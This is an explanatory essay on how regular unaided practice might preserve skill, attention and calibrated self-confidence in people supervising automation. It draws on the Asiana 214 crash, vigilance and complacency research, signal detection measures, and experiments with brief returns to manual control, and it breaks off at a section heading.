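# How regular unaided practice affects attention and self-confidence in people who work with automation

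## What people can lose besides skill when automation does the work

When a machine does a task, a person usually still watches it. Pilots watch autopilots, plant operators watch control systems, and doctors and office workers check what software suggests. In this supervisory work, the person does little by hand but has to notice when the system fails or reaches its limits and then resume the task (the takeover). A common worry is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because automation now does the work that used it. A common remedy is unaided practice, which means doing the task or making the judgment without the automation that normally does it or advises on it. Such practice plausibly maintains skills, but whether it also keeps people attentive and their self-confidence accurate is a separate question, as an airliner crash in 2013 helps to show.

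### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco's airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The runway's glideslope, a radio signal that shows crews whether they are above or below the proper descent path, was out of service because of construction, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye.

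*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the sequence of errors. The crew came in too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected a new autopilot mode. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That switched the autothrottle, which normally holds the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

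From then on nobody was managing the speed. Cox, an NTSB investigator, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft sank from 1,500 feet to 86 and slowed from 169 knots to 109. Somebody pushed the throttles forward 28 seconds after the speed fell below the target of 137 knots. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, quotes Cox's colleague William Bramble as saying that the instructor monitoring the approach missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying missed it for at least 24. In Cox's view, normal approach thrust at 500 feet would have been enough for a safe landing.

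The crew failed to monitor their airspeed and the autothrottle's mode. The NTSB attributed the poor airspeed monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy here means that the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they hardly checked it themselves.

The pilot flying the Asiana plane that crashed at SFO had been uneasy about the approach. KQED's *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash* quotes the summary of his interviews with investigators. He had close to 10,000 hours with Asiana but fewer than 45 in the 777. He always found a visual approach in a heavy airplane "very stressful, very difficult". Asked whether he had worried about his ability to fly this one, he answered "very concerned, yea". But other crews had been landing that way, so he felt he could not say that he was unable to.

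Asiana's policy gave him little chance to get used to it. The airline wanted full use of all automation and, according to the NTSB, did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides record that Asiana pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. A former Asiana pilot told the board that crews rarely got to practise visual approaches and that many trainees "did not feel confident", KQED reported. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline's chief executive, the board asked for more manual flight in training and on regular flights "to improve pilot proficiency". The board gave no other reason in that sentence, and it did not promise that hand flying would make pilots more watchful or more sure of themselves.

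### Skill, attention and confidence come apart

It is tempting to call all of this "rusty pilots" and move on. But flying the approach badly is a problem of skill, failing to notice that the speed needed managing is a problem of attention, and doubting that one can fly a visual approach at all is a problem of self-confidence, a person's belief that they can do a particular task well unaided. (Some studies call this self-efficacy.)

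We cannot tell from the crash alone how much each of these mattered, or whether automation caused them. The pilot had fewer than 45 hours in the 777, so he may never have had the skill in that aircraft to lose. He described his doubts after the crash, when anybody would remember having had some. His failure to abort the landing also had other plausible causes. He told investigators that the decision belonged to the instructor, who was senior to him, while Bramble thought that each man believed the other was responsible. The losses are easier to tell apart in other cases.

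People can lose attention while keeping their skill. During the Second World War, observers in British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition*, they missed more and more signals as the watch went on. They would not have forgotten how to read a radar screen during a single flight. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a later example, in which the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were busy with a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending into the ground. Holding an altitude is a basic part of flying, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation.

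People can also lose skill while keeping their attention and self-confidence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a plant operator who used to control the process by hand and now only watches it. When he takes over again, his timing is off, and the output may swing back and forth around the target instead of moving to it smoothly as it once did. This would happen even if he had been watching closely, caught the fault at once and taken the controls without hesitating. He may even be too confident, since he remembers how good he was.

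Loss of confidence in someone who still has the skill is the hardest loss to document. The closest example in the Asiana story is an anecdote in Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*. Its writer took some of the airline's pilots for an informal simulator flight, lined up with a runway at San Francisco, and asked the pilot beside him whether he would like to land. The pilot declined. He may have doubted himself, but nobody tested whether he could have made the landing. He may also have been obeying the rules out of habit, since the writer adds that trying such a landing in real life might have got him fired. Showing that confidence has dropped on its own requires measuring both what people can do and what they think they can do, and the anecdote includes neither measurement.

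### Two ways of not noticing

Vigilance is sustained attention to a process that rarely requires action. Laboratory study of it began when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar observers were missing submarines. He built the Clock Test, a simulated radar display. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern version, in which a white dot jumps around a circle every two seconds and participants press a button whenever it makes a double jump. This happens 32 times in about 33 minutes. Mackworth's sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Researchers call the decline in detections over time the vigilance decrement.

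A falling detection rate, though, can mean that the watcher has lost sensitivity, becoming worse at telling real faults from normal events, or has adopted a stricter response criterion, seeing as well as before but wanting more evidence before reporting anything. Both can happen together. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces how researchers have separated the two since the early 1960s. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes relying on the detection rate alone because it hides this difference. False alarms must be counted as well, since a watcher who has only become more cautious will raise fewer of them while also catching fewer faults.

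An hour of practice at the controls might make people more willing to report anything that looks odd. They would then catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. A supervisor who judged the practice programme only by the number of faults caught would wrongly conclude that it had improved people's attention.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual definition of automation complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard, and performs worse as a result. The person misses the system's failures or catches them late. The standard depends on the system's reliability, because it can be sensible to check a very reliable system only rarely. Experts become complacent as well as novices. Unlike the lapses of Mackworth's observers, who had too little to do, complacency may appear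 only when hands-on tasks compete with monitoring and draw people's attention away from it.

On that description, Asiana 214 looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement. The crew were busy rather than bored, since they were late with the flaps and the checklist and were trying to stop a rapid descent. Bramble's explanation, in Rosenkrans, is that people monitor automated quantities less as their manual workload goes up. The awkward implication for unaided practice is that manual work does not make people attentive to everything. Steering by hand took up the attention of the pilot flying, and he missed the speed, which he thought was still controlled automatically.

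Doing the work themselves may keep people's minds from wandering. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, had volunteers spend one 45-minute session choosing how to steer a simulated drone around obstacles and another approving a machine's choices. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about where their attention was. In the first half of the session, the two conditions did not differ reliably. In the second half, the median share of reports in which people's minds had wandered was 80% with automation and 40% without. The study had only six participants and relied on self-reports, and with one system error per automated session, it could hardly show whether mind wandering made anyone miss a failure. But the gap appeared after about half an hour, far too soon for loss of skill to explain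 it.

### Being confident and being right

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a doctor says she is 80% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, and about 80 turn out correct, she is well calibrated. She is overconfident if only 60 are correct and underconfident if 95 are. Calibration also applies to people's confidence that they can do something, such as land an aircraft without a glideslope.

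More confidence is therefore not always better. The Asiana pilot's worry about the visual approach was, sadly, accurate. What he got wrong was his belief about the autothrottle, and that is trust in a machine, which is a different thing from self-confidence. A pep talk before the flight would have made his calibration worse. Practice that leaves people feeling better without making them any better does the same, and practice so hard that it scares competent people can do damage in the other direction, because someone who could take over may then wait too long. (Self-confidence also bears on how readily people hand a task to the machine to begin with.)

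### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is still the classic explanation of why automation should cause these problems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. *AI and the ironies of automation* now applies her reasoning to people who oversee AI agents.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the rest and take over when something abnormal happens. Abnormal conditions call for unusual actions, so the operator then needs to be more skilled than average. But physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people build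 it up only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

People can also lose track of what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

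Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

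In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge also discussed confidence. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She wrote that one result of skill is that the operator "knows he can take-over adequately if ...". Without that confidence, the job is very boring yet carries great responsibility. This is a good observation, but it is based on one plant and no measurements.

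"Ironies of Automation", the paper usually cited in support of regular unaided practice, recommends letting operators use hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them a simulator. Lisanne Bainbridge offered this as a way to maintain skills and long-term knowledge, and did not claim that it would make people better at monitoring. For monitoring, she recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using for control, but may be no better than people monitoring automation at noticing changes in others.

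### The claim to test

The claim that regular unaided practice protects attention and confidence as well as skill depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

Unaided practice helps attention only if doing the task by hand makes people attend to the signals that matter in a failure, and if some of that attention persists once the automation is back on. If it lasts only minutes, people would need to practice during the shift, but if it lasts months, an occasional session would be enough. Practice also has to make people better at telling failures from normal operation, or at least willing enough to report possible failures that they catch enough extra ones to justify the extra false alarms.

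Practice could help attention partly by improving skill. Bramble points out that after disconnecting the autopilot, the Asiana pilot never trimmed the aircraft, which would have removed the need for a steady pull on the control column. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force, so the extra pull needed as the speed fell was hard to feel. The NTSB judged that with more manual flying in training he would most likely have trimmed better, recognized the falling airspeed and added power. If so, better technique would have helped him notice the problem. But this judgment concerns one flight, and Bramble himself, quoted in Rosenkrans, says that overreliance on automation is "difficult to eliminate through practice and training".

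To correct people's confidence in their own skill, practice has to show them how well they did, since repetition without feedback can leave a wrong belief unchanged. Their belief then has to become more accurate, which for some people means becoming less confident. The corrected belief also has to change what they do. The Asiana pilot already doubted that he could fly the approach, but he flew it anyway because everyone else was doing it.

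## Choosing the tasks to practise and measuring unaided performance

People can't practise every task by hand, and an organisation that tried to make them would lose most of the benefit of automation. It has to choose which tasks they practise and then check whether the practice helped.

Industries with dangerous plants have long had methods for choosing which tasks to train. *DOE-HDBK-1078-94* (1994), a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook for nuclear facilities, describes a typical one. Trainers list every task in a job, then ask people who hold the job and their supervisors to rate each task's importance (how bad it would be to get it wrong), difficulty and frequency. A decision tree turns the average ratings into one of three recommendations. People can learn "no train" tasks on the job, while "train" tasks need formal instruction and "overtrain" tasks need formal instruction plus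 periodic practice. Importance and difficulty normally count for more than frequency, and a committee checks the final list.

Automation upsets the frequency rating. An airliner slows down and lands on every flight, but its crew may hardly ever manage the speed themselves. For automated work, the rating should count only the times people do the task without the automation. The ratings also leave out how the automation might fail, which four more questions can cover:

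1. Can the automation fail at this task, or be missing when somebody needs it?
2. If it fails, is it a person's job to notice?
3. How long would that person have to put things right?
4. Does anyone still do the task often enough without the automation?

These questions guide judgment but don't produce a score. The case for regular unaided practice is strongest when the automation can fail, a person has to notice the failure, time is short and people rarely do the task themselves. If a reliable alarm announces the failure, people can skip practising detection and work on the takeover. If people would have days to respond, they can look up the procedure or phone a colleague, so one competent person in the organisation may be enough, but if they would have only seconds, whoever is on duty has to be competent. If staff already do the task by hand every week, extra sessions add little.

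A narrowly described task is easier to practise and assess. Natali (2025) reviewed research on AI and doctors' skills and listed physical examination, differential diagnosis, clinical judgment and communication with patients as vulnerable. The list is a useful warning, but clinical judgment is too broad to schedule as an exercise. The Energy Department's handbook gives a narrower example, "Start up the emergency core cooling pump", which someone can practise at a set time and an examiner can mark.

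The handbook also tells trainers to check first that training is the right remedy, since faulty equipment or bad procedures can cause poor performance too. If operators miss a change because the display barely shows it, the display needs fixing.

### Three tasks

Every pilot needs to practise managing airspeed on a visual approach, the task the Asiana crew neglected. If the autothrottle stops controlling the speed, as it did there, the pilots must notice in well under a minute, which leaves no time to bring in a specialist. At an airline that discourages manual flying, they also get few chances to manage the speed themselves. The practice has to include keeping track of the speed, so steering while the autothrottle does the rest is not enough.

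Looking for precancerous growths during a colonoscopy is a less obvious task to practise. Some doctors use an AI tool that draws a box around anything suspicious on the screen. In *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, Rosenbluth quotes Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London, who says that even a change in overhead lighting can make AI results go "completely wrong and haywire". The doctor has to spot any growth the tool misses while it is still in view, and if she misses it too, no alarm alerts her later. She searches unaided only if the clinic sometimes turns the tool off.

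A doctor who uses AI to help find growths still steers the instrument by hand in every procedure, so what she needs to practise is the searching. Rosenbluth mentions a small eye-tracking study in which doctors using the AI tended to look less at the edges of the image. Practice cases should therefore include some growths near the edges.

Treating acid reflux allows much more time to correct a mistake. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes an arrangement in which patients get information right away and see the doctor only if treatment fails or they have warning signs. Patients used to wait as long as six months for an appointment. The system can still miss a warning sign, and somebody has to notice, but in most cases the patient can come back and the doctor can look again. The doctor also still sees the difficult patients, so she has little reason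 to practise on the easy ones. Her time would be better spent checking a sample of the patients the system did not refer.

These answers may change. Pandolfino, one of the doctors in the article, has developed an algorithm to help less specialised gastroenterologists diagnose and treat patients with more severe reflux. If clinics adopt it widely, fewer doctors will work out the hard cases themselves, and the answer to the fourth question will change. Whoever runs a practice programme should revisit the questions whenever more of the work is automated.

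### Skills that people can afford to lose

There is a serious case for letting some skills go. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which work through small cuts, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. He says that 15 to 20 years later, the technology has improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

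Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gives gentler examples of lost skills. He says in Rosenbluth that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, although doctors commonly did so in the 1700s. He says in the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* that he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine".

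The argument behind these examples is easy to underrate out of nostalgia. People value a skill mostly for its results. If a new method gets better results and also includes a way to recover when it fails, practising the old method takes time from learning the new one. It may also mean giving some patients worse treatment so that their doctors can stay in practice. People have also worried in the past about losing skills that hardly anyone now misses.

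However, Chehade's account leaves out the years before the technology caught up, when a patient with a bad complication still needed someone who could open the abdomen. He also referred to "many" of the complications, not all of them. Wachter points out that not every health system has AI tools today, so a doctor who has come to depend on one may move to a job where she has to work without it.

Ahmad's reply would hold even if every hospital had the tools. Developers train an algorithm for a particular moment, and it may get worse as the world changes. Unlike a stethoscope, it needs doctors to catch its mistakes, and Ahmad asks, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?"

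This is convincing for colonoscopy, where checking the tool and doing the task both consist mostly of looking for growths. It is less convincing where people can recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. For example, a driver who can't read a map may still notice that her satnav's route follows a farm track. In such cases, practising the whole task may be an indirect way to maintain the ability to check. Bainbridge's doubt also applies here, since people who control a process by hand may notice changes only in the variables they are using.

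People can let a skill go when the new technology handles its own failures, or when failures are obvious and leave time to get help. This is usually true of map reading. Ahmad's argument applies to tasks in which the automation can be wrong without any sign of it and a person is the main safeguard, such as finding growths or watching airspeed. Open surgery falls somewhere between, and a hospital can use its own records to decide. If complications rarely require opening the abdomen, and the hospital can get a surgeon who knows how within minutes, then a few surgeons could keep up the skill for everybody.

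Practising the right skills may not preserve them. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," says Yuichi Mori in Scientific American. He co-wrote the study in which doctors found fewer growths on their own after three months with an AI tool. A hospital that starts practice sessions should therefore measure the results, and it can't rely on the doctors' own impressions. Wachter says the decline is obvious in data from thousands of procedures, but he doubts that each doctor noticed it.

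### Seeing less or reporting less

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to tell whether someone monitoring for faults who catches fewer of them has lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter response criterion. Their method needs both the hit rate (the share of faults the person reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal events the person reports as faults).

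Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faults give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some faults look less suspicious than some normal events. The watcher reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen level. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from faults and from normal events, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance between the watcher's chosen level and the neutral point, where the evidence favours neither a fault nor a normal event.

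d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell faults from normal events. A positive c means the person leans towards not reporting, and a negative c means they lean towards reporting.

Suppose an operator catches 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of normal events. Then z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. A year later, the operator catches only 60%. It looks as though his attention has collapsed. But his false alarms have also fallen, to 3%, and the formulas give nearly the same sensitivity with a much higher criterion. The last row of the table shows what a real loss of sensitivity could look like. (All the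 numbers are invented.)

| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| A year later, less ready to report | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| A year later, less able to see | 70% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

The operator in the last row catches more faults than the one above him but is worse at telling faults from normal events. Using hit rates alone to decide which of them needs retraining would therefore pick the wrong operator.

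In real workplaces, a change in criterion can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in criterion, meaning the amount of evidence inspectors want before they call an item faulty. Remedies that work for this would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. In the 1940s, it emerged that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they wanted different amounts of evidence. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low criterion first, and then to look again at the suspicious ones with a high one.

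A lower criterion isn't automatically an improvement. If practice returns the cautious operator to his original 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and one event in 1,000 is a real fault, he will catch one more fault and raise about 350 more false alarms over 5,000 events. That is worthwhile if each fault could kill people and each false alarm takes only a glance at a dial to check, but not if each false alarm shuts down a plant. The organisation has to weigh missed faults against false alarms itself, because no formula for sensitivity can do so.

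d′ and c are easy to calculate once you have reliable hit and false-alarm rates, which are harder to get. In Excel, with the hit rate in cell A1 and the false-alarm rate in B1, d′ is `=NORMSINV(A1)-NORMSINV(B1)` and c is `=-(NORMSINV(A1)+NORMSINV(B1))/2`.

Someone who catches every fault has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faults and normal events. An operator with 10 hits out of 10 and no false alarms in 100 normal events then gets rates of about 95% and 0.5%, and a d′ of about 4.3. Stanislaw and Todorov say that advocates of this correction recommend making it every time, even when no rate is 0% or 100%.

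Small numbers of faults are a bigger problem. If a test contains ten faults, a drop from eight catches to six could easily be luck, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in three even if nothing had changed. With fifty faults in each test, a difference as large as a drop from 80% to 60% would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. Few workplaces can arrange fifty faults per person, so recorded cases and simulators are more practical. Pooling several people's results also helps, but only if they have similar sensitivity and criteria.

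The tester also has to count normal events. With X-rays, each image is one event. Control-room monitoring has no natural units, so the tester has to divide the monitoring period into intervals of, say, a minute and use the same length throughout.

The measure d′ separates sensitivity from response bias only if the evidence follows a bell curve for both faults and normal events, with the same spread. The tester can't check this from yes-or-no answers. If people instead rate each event on a scale from "certainly normal" to "certainly faulty", the tester can check whether the spreads match.

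### Scoring confidence

Calibration needs two numbers from each person, the average confidence they stated and the proportion of answers they got right.

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − proportion correct

Average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Suppose one operator reports 60% confidence on average and gets 80% of her answers right. Her score is 60 − 80 = −20 percentage points, so she is underconfident. A colleague who reports 90% confidence and gets 70% right scores 90 − 70 = +20 points, so he is overconfident. Good practice would raise her confidence and either lower his or raise his skill.

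On average, the two people are 75% confident and get 75% of their answers right, so as a group they look perfectly calibrated. A programme that reports only the group average could miss both problems, so each person needs a separate score.

Errors can also cancel out within one person's results, so somebody who is too sure on hard cases and not sure enough on easy ones can score zero. The score is therefore worth calculating separately for easy and hard cases, and for faults and normal events. If only one event in 100 is a fault, an operator who calls everything normal with 99% confidence will be well calibrated but miss every fault.

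The formula also works for physical tasks. Before each simulated landing, a pilot can state her chance of touching down within set limits. After twenty landings, her average prediction can be compared with the share of landings that met them. General ratings of trust and self-confidence can't be checked this way because they have no right answer.

### Making the test fair

Telling people which fault to expect in a test makes them look more prepared than they are, because people perform better when they know what is coming. Casner and colleagues tested eighteen pilots on an aerodynamic stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when the event was a surprise.

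It is hard to surprise people in a simulator. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain immediately. It included more of these than of events meant to startle, because the researchers expected trouble surprising enough of the pilots. For a workplace test, this suggests varying the type and timing of the fault and running many sessions in which nothing fails. Staff can know that tests happen without knowing when. At least one fault should also be new to them, because, as *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* points out, training can't fully cover the unexpected events pilots will face.

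The test cases used before and after practice must be equally difficult, because an easier second test could raise scores even if the practice had no effect. One way to match them is to try the cases on people outside the programme, divide the cases into two sets with similar scores, and have half the participants start with one set and half with the other. It also helps to have a comparison group that takes both tests without the practice in between, because an unaided test is itself some practice and people may improve just from taking it.

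People need to record their confidence before they learn the answer, because once they know they were right, they tend to remember having been sure. The Asiana pilot's account of his worries has the same weakness, because he gave it after the crash.

Noticing a fault, deciding to step in and performing the task need separate scores, because a person can succeed at one and fail at another. When Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled unexpectedly before crashing in 2009, the crew stepped in, but they pulled back on the controls, which is the wrong response to a stall, and overrode the automatic safety system. They would have passed a test that measured only whether pilots took control, while the Asiana crew would have failed it because they did not notice the speed in time.

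In a test, people can press one button when something looks odd and another when they take over. The time from the fault to the first press measures noticing. The time between presses measures deciding, along with how often the person takes over when nothing is wrong. Performing needs a standard that suits the task, such as height lost or whether the aircraft recovered. (Asking people to press a button may make them more watchful than usual, so some sessions should do without it.)

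Eye trackers can help assess whether people notice automation failures, but they aren't conclusive. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. But when other researchers moved that display to the middle of the screen, people still missed failures, so having it in front of them didn't ensure that they attended to it.

A test with the automation off shows whether people can still do the task. To find out whether practice has made them better supervisors, testers need to leave the automation on and see whether people catch its mistakes. A programme can succeed on one test and fail on the other. The second test should come at different intervals after practice, to show how long any effect lasts.

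Regular testing need not be a huge undertaking. Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, the AAMC article notes. Wachter suggests designing AI tools that sometimes test the user instead of just answering.

### What complacency questionnaires can tell you

A questionnaire costs much less than any of these methods. The older standard one, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." That statement is mostly about trust in machines, and it is badly dated. The scale's designers sorted the statements into four groups after testing 139 people. Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 statements they could obtain to 475 people online, and the answers fit neither those four groups nor a single scale.

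The same team wrote ten new statements. Half concern using automation to lighten one's workload. The other half concern monitoring, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Then they asked how often people would check the automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. People who thought monitoring was a waste of time expected to do less of it, with a correlation of −0.38. Attitudes to workload predicted almost nothing. (Anyone using the scale should know that a high monitoring score means less willingness to monitor. One passage in the paper gives the opposite impression, but the wording of the statements leaves little doubt.)

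The new scale can measure what people think about monitoring, and it might help identify a team that considers monitoring pointless. But the study only compared people's views on monitoring with what they said they would do, and nobody had to catch a real failure. The participants were mostly ordinary users of things like car navigation, and pilots or plant operators might answer differently. Merritt and colleagues call for studies that use eye tracking or measure how long people take to spot failures.

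The scale would be an especially poor way to judge a practice programme. After a month of sessions meant to make them more watchful, people know which answer their employer wants, and they may even believe it. But someone who sincerely agrees that automation needs watching can still miss a falling airspeed.

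## Short returns to manual control during a shift

Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift to preserve skill. In the early 1990s, psychologists at the Catholic University of America in Washington asked whether such a period would also help people notice when the automation failed. They had people do an automated task themselves for ten minutes and then switched the automation back on. This was a planned return to manual control rather than a takeover, since nothing had gone wrong.

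After those ten minutes, people caught many more of the automation's failures than before. This result is encouraging for anyone setting up unaided practice, but easy to overinterpret.

### Watching the gauges

Most of these experiments used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation that runs on a desktop computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes its three tasks, which run side by side on the screen. In the tracking task, people use a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at the right level, and now and then a pump stops working for a minute. In the monitoring task, they watch four gauges showing engine temperature and pressure, and press a key when a pointer drifts from its normal position.

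To study complacency, the researchers automated the gauge task and had people do the other two by hand. Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable times in each ten-minute period. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. People knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to back it up.

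*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used this set-up to test how the automation's reliability affects the people watching it. Forty people took part in two experiments. For some, the automation always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

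People whose automation never changed caught only about 32% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, according to Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy progress report. People had caught more than 75% when they worked by hand with the same two other tasks to do. The difference in detection between constant and alternating reliability was clear after about 20 minutes. According to the 1992 report, the alternating group detected more than 80% after the fourth ten-minute block.

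Whether the constant automation was good or poor made no reliable difference. People with the poor version had seven misses to catch in every block and people with the good version had two, yet both groups did about equally badly. So a lack of failures to practise on can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that when something behaves the same way each time people meet it, they settle early on a view of it and stop questioning it.

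The habit also persisted when the researchers shut the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved, but they still didn't reach the level of the alternating group.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very well at every level of reliability. They evidently knew what a malfunction looked like, and missed it when they were busy with other tasks. Pilots also did worse with automation. In a comparison in Morrison's report, eight experienced pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% of the ones their automation missed.

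In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether these results hold for more reliable automation, since real cockpit systems miss far fewer than two faults in sixteen. The automation failed only once, either in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session or in the last ten. Among people doing all three tasks, more caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well at both times.

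### Ten minutes by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, then tested a short return to manual control. Participants worked through three 30-minute sessions, and the automation monitored the gauges for the first 40 minutes. For the next ten minutes, everyone in one group monitored the gauges manually. In another group, people did so only if they had been catching too few of the automation's failures. Control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout. The automation monitored the gauges for everyone during the last 40 minutes, and the researchers counted how many of its failures people caught.

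Morrison's report contains early accounts of what appears to be the same experiment, and these give the numbers. Eighteen people who weren't pilots took part. In the first 40 minutes, every group caught about 35% of the automation's failures. Afterwards, the two groups that had handled the gauges themselves averaged about 62%. One account compares the groups in the first ten minutes after the automation came back on, when people who had done the task by hand caught about 60% and the control group roughly 30%. The gap then narrowed. (The accounts disagree about whether there were three sessions or four. The 1996 paper has three.)

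Experienced pilots showed a similar gain, though they started from a higher level.

These are large effects, but the experiment had only eighteen people in three groups, or about six per group. The control group carried on without a ten-minute rest or ten minutes of some other new activity, so the experiment can't show that people had to do this particular task by hand to benefit. The researchers also warned people before the automation resumed, which may have drawn attention to the gauges.

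According to a summary chapter in Morrison's report, detection went back to roughly its level at the start of the experiment, then declined at essentially the same rate as the first time. The ten minutes of manual control seem to have restored detection temporarily without making people more resistant to complacency.

If so, resetting it a second time should also help. In a follow-up, people who weren't pilots took over the gauges twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between. After the first return to manual control, their detection was better overall than before. The researchers concluded that repeated returns might eliminate the problem "for an indefinite period of time". Two returns in an afternoon are weak evidence for that. The schedule is also demanding, because people do the task by hand for ten minutes in every thirty.

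These experiments measured effects over minutes, mostly in students and other people with no experience of the job, so they don't show what an hour of practice each week or month would do. If anything, they suggest that an occasional session wouldn't keep people watchful, since a gain that shrinks within 40 minutes is unlikely to last for days. Monthly practice might still help attention more slowly, for example by making manual work easier and leaving people with attention to spare, but that needs separate evidence. The detection rates also don't show whether ten minutes of manual control changes people's self-confidence.

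### Why it might work

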